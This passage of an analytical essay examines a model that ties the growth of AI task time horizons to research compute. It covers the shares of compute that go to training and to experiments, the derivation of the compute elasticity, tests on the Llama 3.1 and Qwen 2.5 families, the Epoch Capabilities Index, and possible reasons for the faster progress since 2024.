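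Final training runs can also be a misleading guide to research compute, because the compute they use can fall while the total rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, because it had found more to gain from further training after the main run and was under pressure to release a product. Yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

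On two estimates, OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly in 2025 than its long-run average of about 3.3-fold. The first is based on spending, which rose 1.8-fold, from $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so that increase buys about 2.3 times the operations. The second is based on capacity. OpenAI's total capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, but the share for R&D fell from roughly three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half, so research compute grew about threefold.

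Time horizons were growing faster than before at the same time. This is some evidence against a model in which research compute drives them, though one year at one company is not enough to refute it. Anthropic's models have had the longest horizons METR has measured since late 2025, but the compute series doesn't include Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's compute is probably growing even faster than OpenAI's. Some of the progress in 2025 also came from compute that companies used in 2024, because they release models some time after buying the compute.

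### How much compute goes to experiments?

Steady growth in research compute guarantees steady growth in training and experiments only if their shares stay constant, as the model assumes.

OpenAI's 2024 spending is the most direct evidence for a company at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost roughly $500 million. Whitfill and colleagues' robustness check takes its one-tenth share from this estimate. The rest of the $5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

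The estimate is rough because OpenAI does not publish the size of its training runs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere is fairly secure.

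Two Chinese companies with much smaller budgets show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these amounts with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

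These figures are shares of spending, but the model uses shares of operations. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments, because researchers deal with failed jobs and wait between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore yields fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. If utilization were half as high in experiments as in final runs, final training's 10% share of OpenAI's spending would correspond to about 18% of operations.

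Open developers keep more detailed records. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours used to develop and train Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development took 82.2% of those hours and final runs took 17.8%. For the institute's earlier models, the split was about even.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the change to the growing number of training stages. A modern language model first learns from a large body of text, then goes through several shorter stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Developers have to experiment with each stage separately. For Olmo 3, development took 68.5% of the compute in the first stage but more than 91% in each of the later stages that Morrison and colleagues group as post-training. They expect development's share to rise further as the process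 becomes more complicated.

The share of compute used for experiments also depends on how novel the project is. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) uses logs from Kyutai, the French laboratory that built the speech model Moshi. Developing Moshi's fairly conventional base language model took about 6.5 times as much compute as its final run. For the main speech model, which worked in a new way, the ratio was about 40. A developer's experimental share can therefore change from one project to the next, even if its methods and budget stay the same.

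Older estimates suggest that final runs used to take a larger share of development compute. Cottier and colleagues put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, so the final run typically took about 45%. They relied partly on models from 2020 to 2022, such as Meta's language model OPT, whose developers estimated that the whole project had cost about twice as much as its largest run. The newer figures mostly lie between 10% and 23%. The size of the decline is uncertain because the companies and methods differ, but the Olmo models show a decline within a single organisation.

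A changing share makes the model only somewhat less accurate, because compute that moves from training to experiments still raises effective compute through better algorithms. If research compute quadruples every year while the share of final runs falls from 45% to 10% over four years, training compute grows about 2.7-fold a year and experimental compute about 4.5-fold. With the return to research at 0.95, effective compute then grows at a rate about 10% lower than it would with constant shares. The formula would be exact if the two shares were proportional to their returns, which at 0.95 means an almost even split, but the recent figures are far from that.

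This calculation uses shares from different developers because nobody outside OpenAI knows how its own split has changed since 2018. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of R&D spending among researchers, data and different uses of compute as one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve by publishing their figures. If the experimental share is already near 90%, it cannot rise much further, and experimental compute can grow only about as fast as total research compute, even if the share used for final runs keeps shrinking.

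## What do the two constant growth rates imply about the effect of compute?

If two quantities each grow at a constant rate, the ratio of their growth rates is also constant, and it can be calculated without a model. Whitfill and colleagues need their model for the stronger claim that this ratio will stay the same when the growth rate of compute changes.

### From two equations to one ratio

Write g_Y for the growth rate of time horizon, and g_A, g_C and g_E for the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and experimental compute. (g_A is the rate called x in the law of motion.) The derivation starts from Y = F(AC). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

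g_Y = (F′(AC) / Y) · (A · dC/dt + C · dA/dt)

Taking AC out of the second bracket turns the two derivatives into growth rates:

g_Y = [AC · F′(AC) / F(AC)] · (g_C + g_A)

The expression in square brackets is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to effective compute. It equals the compute elasticity γ, because 1% more training compute with the same algorithms means 1% more effective compute. So

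g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore lengthens the time horizon by as much as 1% more training compute does. On the balanced growth path g_A equals (λ/β)g_E, which gives

g_Y = γ(g_C + (λ/β) · g_E)

If training and experiments take fixed shares of research compute, both grow as fast as the total, E + C. Replacing g_C and g_E with the growth rate of the total gives the main result:

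g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β) · g_(E+C)

The proportionality constant c is γ(1 + λ/β). The 1 represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the indirect effect of experiments that improve the algorithms.

### Why γ has to be constant

Nothing in the derivation so far prevents γ from changing as AI systems improve. If it fell, c would fall with it, and the past ratio would be a poor guide to the future. Whitfill and colleagues use the two stylized facts to rule this out, at least for the period they cover. Rearranging the main result gives

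γ = g_Y / [(1 + λ/β) · g_(E+C)]

The numerator is constant by the first stylized fact. In the denominator, g_(E+C) is constant by the second, and λ and β are constant by assumption in the law of motion. So γ must be constant too, which is Lemma 1. This directly implies Proposition 1, that time horizon growth equals a constant c times research compute growth.

A constant γ also determines the shape of F. By definition, γ is the slope of log F against log AC. If the slope is the same everywhere, integrating it gives a straight line,

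log Y = α + γ log(AC)

where α is a constant. Without the logarithms, Y = e^α · (AC)^γ, which is a power function. Any other shape would have bent the trend. For example, if γ had fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 while effective compute kept growing at the same rate, the doubling time of the time horizon would have doubled.

This argument covers only the values of effective compute that AI companies had reached by 2025. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the relationship holds beyond those values, but they consider it reasonable to extend the power function because it has held approximately over many orders of magnitude.

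They also describe the proportionality as causal, because the model's equations represent mechanisms. Larger training runs lengthen the time horizon, and more experiments improve the algorithms. Nothing else in the model changes over time, so slower compute growth must slow the growth of the time horizon. The stylized facts determine only the shape of F. Someone who doubts either mechanism, or thinks the model leaves out an important one, has no reason to accept the causal reading, even if both trend lines are straight.

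### What the numbers imply

We can calculate c from Whitfill and colleagues' estimates. They estimate γ at 0.454 by comparing language models of different sizes within the same family. They estimate algorithmic growth at 1.265 per year, which means that A rises about 3.5-fold annually. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at 1.19 per year, so effective compute must grow at 1.19 / 0.454, or about 2.62 per year. Subtracting 1.265 for algorithms leaves 1.35 for training compute, or about 3.9-fold growth a year. Dividing 1.19 by 1.35 gives a c of 0.88.

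With a γ of 0.454, doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%, and doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. Larger training runs account for 52% of the horizon's growth and better algorithms for 48%.

These figures fit together so well partly because Whitfill and colleagues calculated algorithmic growth as a remainder. They divided horizon growth by γ and subtracted the growth of training compute, so reversing the calculation mostly recovers the compute growth they started from. The remainder is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.667 to 3.614, or roughly a 2-fold to 37-fold increase per year.

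Independent figures for compute growth give somewhat different values of c. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth implies a c of 0.74, while fourfold growth implies 0.86 and sixfold implies 0.66. OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly, at roughly the same rate as time horizon, so c is about 1 on that measure. A reasonable range for the period up to 2025 is therefore 0.7 to 1.

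### What the two facts leave open

The stylized facts determine c but not the two quantities it is made of. A large γ with a small return to research gives the same c as a small γ with a large return. The table shows three combinations that fit a seven-month doubling time and 3.9-fold compute growth. The last two columns show the horizon's eventual doubling time if one use of compute stopped growing while the other kept growing as before.

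| γ | λ/β | Yearly growth of A | Doubling time if training compute stops growing | Doubling time if experimental compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 1.9-fold | 22 months | 10 months |
| 0.454 | 0.94 | 3.5-fold | 14 months | 14 months |
| 0.3 | 1.93 | 14-fold | 11 months | 21 months |

If growth in training compute and experimental compute slows together, all three combinations give the same forecast. Whitfill and colleagues can therefore forecast a general slowdown without knowing γ or λ/β, by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio. But companies do change one use of compute without the other. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation before GPT-5, whose final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. In the model, any improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 must have come from better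 algorithms. Predicting the effect of such a decision requires separate values for γ and λ/β.

A constant ratio of growth rates is also weak evidence that compute causes time horizon growth, because any two exponential trends have one. Whitfill and colleagues mention that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, a growth rate of 0.47. Time horizons grew at about 2.5 times that rate, so a model with staff as the only input could fit the same straight line with a constant of 2.5. That model would predict no slowdown if compute growth fell but staff kept growing at the same rate.

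A less extreme alternative keeps the effect of training compute but has algorithms improve at 1.265 a year for reasons unrelated to experimental compute, perhaps because researchers keep having good ideas. The stylized facts would be the same, and γ would still be constant. But halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by 26% instead of 50%, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to 9.4 instead of 14. The difference comes entirely from the law of motion, and the stylized facts are not a test of it.

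Some causation also runs in the opposite direction, because better AI systems bring in revenue and investment that pay for more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It says Anthropic and OpenAI can acquire chips faster than the rest of the industry because their revenue and funding are growing fast. Compute growth is therefore partly a result of longer time horizons, and the past ratio overstates or understates what a company would gain from extra compute alone.

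The lemma has a similar weakness, because nobody observes A directly. If γ had been falling while algorithmic progress accelerated, the two changes could have cancelled out and left a straight line. The model excludes this by assuming constant exponents and a balanced growth path. Direct measurements of γ would help, but Whitfill and colleagues concede that a constant γ is also consistent with other models.

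The best evidence of compute's effect would come from a period in which only compute growth changed. Both trends were too smooth between 2019 and 2025 to provide such a period.

### When training and experiments grow at different rates

The main result also depends on training and experiments keeping fixed shares of research compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate the error if they don't. Let s_C and s_E be the shares of training and experiments, which add up to 1. The growth rate of the total is the weighted average s_C · g_C + s_E · g_E. Substituting this into the equation with separate growth rates gives

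g_Y = γ[(1 + λ/β) · g_(E+C) + ε]

where the correction is

ε = (s_E − (λ/β) · s_C) · (g_C − g_E)

The correction disappears if either bracket is zero. The growth bracket, g_C − g_E, is zero when training and experiments grow at the same rate. The share bracket is zero when the ratio of experiments to training equals λ/β. Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible.

The share condition almost certainly fails at OpenAI. With 90% of research compute in experiments, 10% in training and a return to research (λ/β) of 0.95, the share bracket is 0.9 − 0.095, or about 0.8. It would be zero only if λ/β were 9. Epoch AI's 90% estimate includes some work other than experiments, but even if training's share were 30%, the bracket would still be about 0.4. The main result therefore relies on training and experimental compute growing at nearly the same rate.

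The uncorrected formula can understate the doubling time by nearly half. Suppose a company with this 90/10 split keeps quadrupling its experimental compute every year but stops increasing the size of its final training runs. Training was such a small part of its total research compute that the total still grows at a rate of about 3.5-fold a year, almost as fast as before. With γ at 0.454, the uncorrected formula predicts a doubling time of 7.5 months, barely longer than before, while the corrected formula predicts about 14 months.

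Whitfill and colleagues still suspect that total research compute is a better input measure than training compute alone. That seems right for estimating the growth of experimental compute, which makes up most of the total, but the total is a poor measure for detecting a change in training runs.

Future shares may also differ from today's. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for producing synthetic training data, 20% for training runs and 5–10% for running the AI systems that do the research. The growth model does not separately represent synthetic data or AI researchers, so defining the two shares would itself require judgment.

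### The ratio since 2024

Time horizons have grown faster since about 2024, which gives a first chance to test whether c is constant. The compute figures for these years are less suitable because the closest available measure is OpenAI's total compute, which grew about 4.1-fold a year.

| Period of horizon growth | Doubling time | Measure of compute | Yearly growth | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | Training compute implied by the model's estimates | 3.9-fold | 0.88 |
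| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | OpenAI's research compute | 3.3-fold | 1.0 |
| First GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 months | OpenAI's total compute | 4.1-fold | 1.3 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | OpenAI's total compute | 4.1-fold | 1.5 |
| First GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 months | World stock of AI chips | 3.3-fold | 1.5 |
| METR's fit since 2024 | 89 days | OpenAI's total compute | 4.1-fold | 2.0 |

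The ratio appears to have risen by at least 30%, and probably by more. The 89-day estimate is the least reliable because it starts from a low point. But even the more cautious estimates are above the earlier range.

Chip totals are a proxy for the research compute in the model, because a company can use additional chips to serve customers. Epoch AI also assumed which mix of chips OpenAI used, and its totals leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers. Including those chips might raise OpenAI's total by 25%, or at most 50%. If the omitted share stayed the same over time, including them would not change the growth rate.

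Anthropic's models also have the longest horizons of this period, while the compute figures are for OpenAI. For c to have stayed at 0.88 while horizons doubled every 4.5 months, research compute would have had to grow about eightfold a year. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the two companies' spending grew at a similar pace. An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, so Anthropic may have expanded faster late in the year. These figures don't suggest eightfold growth, but they aren't precise enough to rule it out.

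Growth in the global supply of compute has slowed, which is the wrong direction to explain the change. Epoch AI found that newly added computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, then about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. The 2023 surge could still have contributed after a delay. If research compute at the leading companies had grown sixfold for a year, a c of 0.88 would give a doubling time of about 5.3 months during that year. This might account for some of the progress in 2024, but it is a poor explanation for continued fast growth up to early 2026.

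### Why might horizons have sped up?

Measurement error could account for part of the increase. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration in the months before that model might be a statistical artifact. If the model's true horizon was 5 hours, c since the first GPT-4 was about 1.1, close to the value of 1 from OpenAI's research compute before 2025. If it was 66 hours, c was about 1.7. Error in this one measurement can therefore remove most of the increase or more than double it.

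METR's extended tests point to a further problem with using time horizon as a general measure of ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But AI systems were weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The higher c may therefore apply mainly to tasks whose solutions a computer can check.

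Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, also works best on those tasks. Developers began to use much more of it in late 2024, when they introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Epoch AI compared trends on several measures of AI capability. On three of them, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, and other accelerating curves fitted some of the measures equally well.

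In the growth model, a better training method raises A, so a single breakthrough speeds up growth only temporarily. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have produced five doublings. With γ at 0.454, the additional 2.7 doublings correspond to a 60-fold increase in effective compute, or more than three years of algorithmic progress at the earlier pace. Reinforcement learning would have to be an exceptionally large improvement to explain all the additional doublings alone.

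Reinforcement learning might have a more lasting effect while developers are still scaling it up, because its compute starts from a small base and can grow much faster than total research compute. That faster growth can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, so c would then fall again.

Reasoning models also use more compute while they answer, which the growth model leaves out. Y depends only on A and C, so a company can raise Y by letting the same AI model work on a problem for longer, without changing the inputs the growth model counts. If this compute per task grows every year, it adds to horizon growth and makes c look larger. Epoch AI cautions that more compute for answers, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The timing of the acceleration therefore can't show how much each contributed.

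Another possibility is a temporary shift of compute into final training runs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the strength of Claude Mythos Preview might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't sustain. Such a shift could raise the ratio through the correction term. Starting from a 90/10 split, training compute would have to grow at least fivefold relative to experimental compute in a year to raise c from 0.88 to 1.3, which would take training's share from 10% to more than a third. A company could do this once, but repeating it would soon leave too little compute for experiments.

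The explanation that most directly contradicts the model is that AI systems have begun to speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Its main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

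If the 80% figure is right, everything else together would have raised the pace only about 1.2-fold. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that causes such as hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The law of motion would predict the same for a one-off breakthrough.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's statement about scaling concerns training compute, but in the growth model, faster growth in experimental compute would also speed up progress. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models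 from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR compared the past year with a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, when time horizons were already growing faster than the old seven-month doubling trend. AI assistance might explain a further acceleration from late 2025, but it probably didn't cause the acceleration that began in 2024. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning fit the 2024 date much better, though measurement error probably exaggerates their effect.

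The effect of a compute slowdown now depends on why the ratio is higher. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.5 months while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and compute growth then halves. If c has risen permanently to 1.3, the doubling time becomes nine months. If c is still 0.88 and the additional growth doesn't depend on compute, the doubling time becomes about seven months. If the additional growth was a temporary gain from new training methods and disappears, the doubling time rises to more than 13 months.

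## Does time horizon rise as a fixed power of training compute?

If γ is constant, as the two stylized facts imply, AI models that share the same algorithms should lie on a straight line on a graph of log time horizon against log training compute:

log Y = α + γ log A + γ log C

The line should be straight, with slope γ. A family of models with better algorithms should lie on a higher, parallel line. If its A is three times as high and γ is 0.454, its horizons are 1.65 times as long at every level of training compute.

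*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a mechanism that would produce such a line. Suppose a task has n steps, and each step fails independently with probability ε. The chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles this number of steps from 69 to 138. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as the same power. For γ to be 0.454, each doubling of compute would have to cut the error rate by 27%.

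In real tasks, one mistake need not cause failure, because a system that notices it can go back and fix it. The mechanism also requires the error rate to keep falling towards zero. If 0.2% of steps failed regardless of model size, no amount of compute would raise the horizon above about 350 steps.

### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill and colleagues tested the prediction on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ greatly in size but were trained in much the same way, so C varies while A stays roughly constant. The Llama models, for example, have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

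The comparison fails if the small models were trained on the large ones' output, as developers often do in a process called distillation. A distilled model performs better than its own training compute would suggest, which makes the line too flat. Whitfill and colleagues say there was little distillation in either family. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) were more cautious about Qwen 2.5. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they included it only in a secondary analysis that kept distilled models.

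The time horizons for the Llama models come from METR's tests. Whitfill and colleagues give these results less weight because the testing was less careful than usual. They inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The method uses estimates of how long each question takes a person to find the horizon that would produce the model's overall score. It assumes that success falls with task length along the usual S-shaped curve, and it allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

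The steepness of the curve can't be calculated from an overall score, so the method uses the average steepness from METR's own tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If every question on a benchmark takes a person an hour and a model answers 80% correctly, the method infers a horizon of about five hours. If the true curve is twice as steep, the horizon is only 2.2 hours. Assuming the wrong steepness distorts the slope as well as the level, and in this example it would double the estimate of γ. METR saw this problem on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose true curve is much steeper than the assumed one, so the method exaggerated the growth in horizons. The method did better on METR's own tasks, where its estimates were usually within 25% of the standard ones.

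The method also fails when a model is guessing. Whitfill and colleagues left the smallest Qwen model out of the results for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because even the second-smallest scored close to chance.

That left 30 data points, each a model's horizon on one benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues gave every combination of family and benchmark its own constant to account for differences in algorithms and question difficulty. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 points and got what they call a shared-slope R² of 0.906.

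### Why the line levels off

The largest models fell below the line. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this may be because Meta trained every Llama model on the same body of text. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore had about 50 times as much text per parameter as the 405-billion-parameter one. Developers of frontier models have probably kept that ratio closer to constant by training larger models on more text.

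To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

loss = L₀ + a/Nᵖ + b/D^q

L₀, a, b, p and q are constants. Training a larger model on the same text reduces the second term but not the third, so beyond some size, a developer would gain more by spending part of the additional compute on more text. Whitfill and colleagues calculated each model's loss, then found the least compute that could have achieved the same loss with the best balance of N and D. They used this figure in place of the model's actual training compute.

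The shared-slope R² rose to 0.949, so the adjustment removed almost half of the variation that the first fit left unexplained. The γ of 0.454 comes from these adjusted data. Applying it to the actual compute of frontier models assumes that their developers stay equally close to the best balance as they scale up. The adjustment also assumes that two models with the same loss benefit equally in time horizon. The Chinchilla formula cannot establish this because it covers only how well models predict text.

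### What the R² can show

The shared-slope R² excludes differences between group averages, where a group is one combination of family and benchmark. The calculation subtracts each group's average log horizon and average log compute from that group's values, then fits a single line to all the groups together. R² is the share of the remaining variation in log horizon that this line explains. It would equal 1 only if every group lay exactly on a straight line and all the lines were parallel.

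The test is good evidence that larger training runs lengthen the horizon within a family, but a high R² can't establish that the compute elasticity is constant, because a straight line fits most smooth rising curves fairly well. Suppose the elasticity fell steadily from 0.9 at the smallest model to zero at the largest, where more compute would no longer help. A straight line through many evenly spaced points on the resulting curve would still have an R² of 0.94.

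The 30 points also provide less information than points from 30 separate models would. A model that happens to do well on one benchmark will probably do well on the others, so its points tend to miss the line in the same direction. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from only two families and don't consider it decisive. They note, though, that the line is reasonably accurate over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

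Errors in individual horizon estimates also affect the slope. METR (2026) says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat smaller for comparisons between models. The largest Llama model used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, so at a γ of 0.454 its horizon should be six times as long. If METR's estimate for one of the two were off by a factor of two, the measured ratio would be three or twelve, and the slope between the two models would be 0.28 or 0.63.

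The slope may also differ between benchmarks. METR found that horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks had doubling times ranging from two to six months. Some of this spread is noise, but if the same growth in effective compute drove all of these trends, the elasticity must vary with the type of task.

### A curve instead of a line

Some bend remained even after the compute adjustment, so Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve:

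log Y = constant + b · (X^ρ − 1)/ρ

X is the adjusted compute, b sets the size of its effect, and ρ determines how much the curve bends. The compute elasticity is now bX^ρ. As ρ approaches zero, the curve becomes the original straight line. The estimated ρ is negative, so the elasticity falls as compute rises. The R² rose to 0.972.

The curve removed almost half of the variation that the straight line had left unexplained. That is a substantial improvement, even though a more flexible formula always fits at least as well. It would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 30 points were independent. The points aren't independent, so Whitfill and colleagues seem right to call the result weak evidence of a falling elasticity. They use the curve as a robustness check, and it lengthens the delays they forecast from a compute slowdown.

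If ρ were −0.1, the curve would imply that each tenfold increase in training compute reduces the elasticity by a fifth. Starting from an elasticity of 0.3, no increase in training compute, however large, could then lengthen the horizon more than 20-fold. That limit follows from the formula Whitfill and colleagues chose, and thirty data points can't establish it.

The historical trend is also evidence against a strong bend. The model's estimates imply that training compute grew 3.9-fold per year. At that rate, a ρ of −0.1 would have cut the elasticity by more than half between 2019 and 2025. If algorithmic progress had been steady, horizon growth would have slowed by the same proportion, but it sped up. Either the bend is much weaker at the frontier, where developers increase data as well as model size, or algorithms improved fast enough to offset it.

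Whether the line bends depends partly on how METR measures difficulty. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's public data with a different conversion from time to difficulty, which predicts success better overall. Changing the conversion stretches some parts of the time scale and compresses others, so a relationship that is straight under one conversion may curve under another.

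### The slope of Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a broader comparison by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, whose original analysis covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in capability minus difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

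Cunningham and colleagues describe capability as close to linear in log training compute across many orders of magnitude, and infer that the elasticity of capability is approximately constant. The linear pattern is informative because the method assumes nothing about compute. But the models come from different years, and later models had better algorithms as well as more compute. Those algorithms could have masked diminishing returns to compute.

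Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of about 6.5 index points per unit of log compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so 6.5 is also the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute. This elasticity and a γ of 0.454 measure different things, so the fact that the first is 14 times the second doesn't mean that compute is 14 times as effective.

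A doubling of time horizon means the same thing whether it is measured in minutes or hours, but the size of an index point is arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. With this definition of capability, GPT-5 is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI had put the two models ten points apart, the elasticity would be 3.25. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the choice of scale doesn't affect their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because another term changes to compensate. The elasticity may also change with the method used to build the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on moving the ECI to a Bayesian model.

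For a fair comparison, we first have to convert capability into time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon is approximately exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58), with capability on their original scale. The formula explained 85% of the variation in log horizons. Multiplying a slope on their scale by 3.69 therefore gives an approximate γ.

| Models compared | Capability gained per unit of log compute | Implied γ |
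|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The last row overestimates γ because it counts gains from better algorithms as gains from compute, a bias Ho and colleagues warn of. The 6.5 comes from the same kind of regression across models. Converting it using the two anchor models gives a γ of 0.8 to 1.0, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses.

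The slopes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 average 0.50, close to Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454. This supports their calculations but isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates use benchmark results for the same families. The two older Llama families have much steeper slopes. An elasticity that falls as compute rises would produce this pattern, since the Llama 3.1 models used more compute. But each family has only about four models, so the difference could also be chance. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the low Llama 3.1 slope and trust it less than the others.

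An error in the 3.69 would change every row by the same proportion, so it can't explain the differences between families. These estimates put γ anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75, and they provide little evidence that all families share one slope.

### Do the results apply to reasoning models?

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Most of their training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Much of the recent progress therefore came from reasoning training, which the test using Llama and Qwen hardly covers.

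Pretraining compute still seems to determine what later training can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that models reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. This upper limit rose consistently with compute. Scores straight out of pretraining were less regular, and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. But the paper uses benchmark scores rather than time horizons, and it combines models with different algorithms, so it doesn't test whether γ is constant.

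Reinforcement learning also complicates the definition of γ. Suppose the horizon rises by 0.45% for each 1% of additional pretraining compute and by 0.2% for each 1% of additional reinforcement learning compute. Increasing both by the same percentage gives a γ of 0.65, while increasing only pretraining gives 0.45. A test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 can estimate only the pretraining part.

Outsiders have little basis for estimating the rest. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling results for reinforcement learning are mostly unpublished, and that there is little data on the training compute of models released since 2024. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, from July 2026, still cites Whitfill and colleagues' results as its evidence for a power function, and mentions that some of the time horizons in those results were inferred from benchmark scores.

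## How much algorithmic progress does more experimental compute buy?

The contribution of experiments to time horizon growth depends on the return to research, λ/β. Estimating λ/β requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the research input, and researchers disagree about both.

On the balanced growth path, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the research input. If g_A and g_I are the two growth rates, then

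λ/β = g_A / g_I

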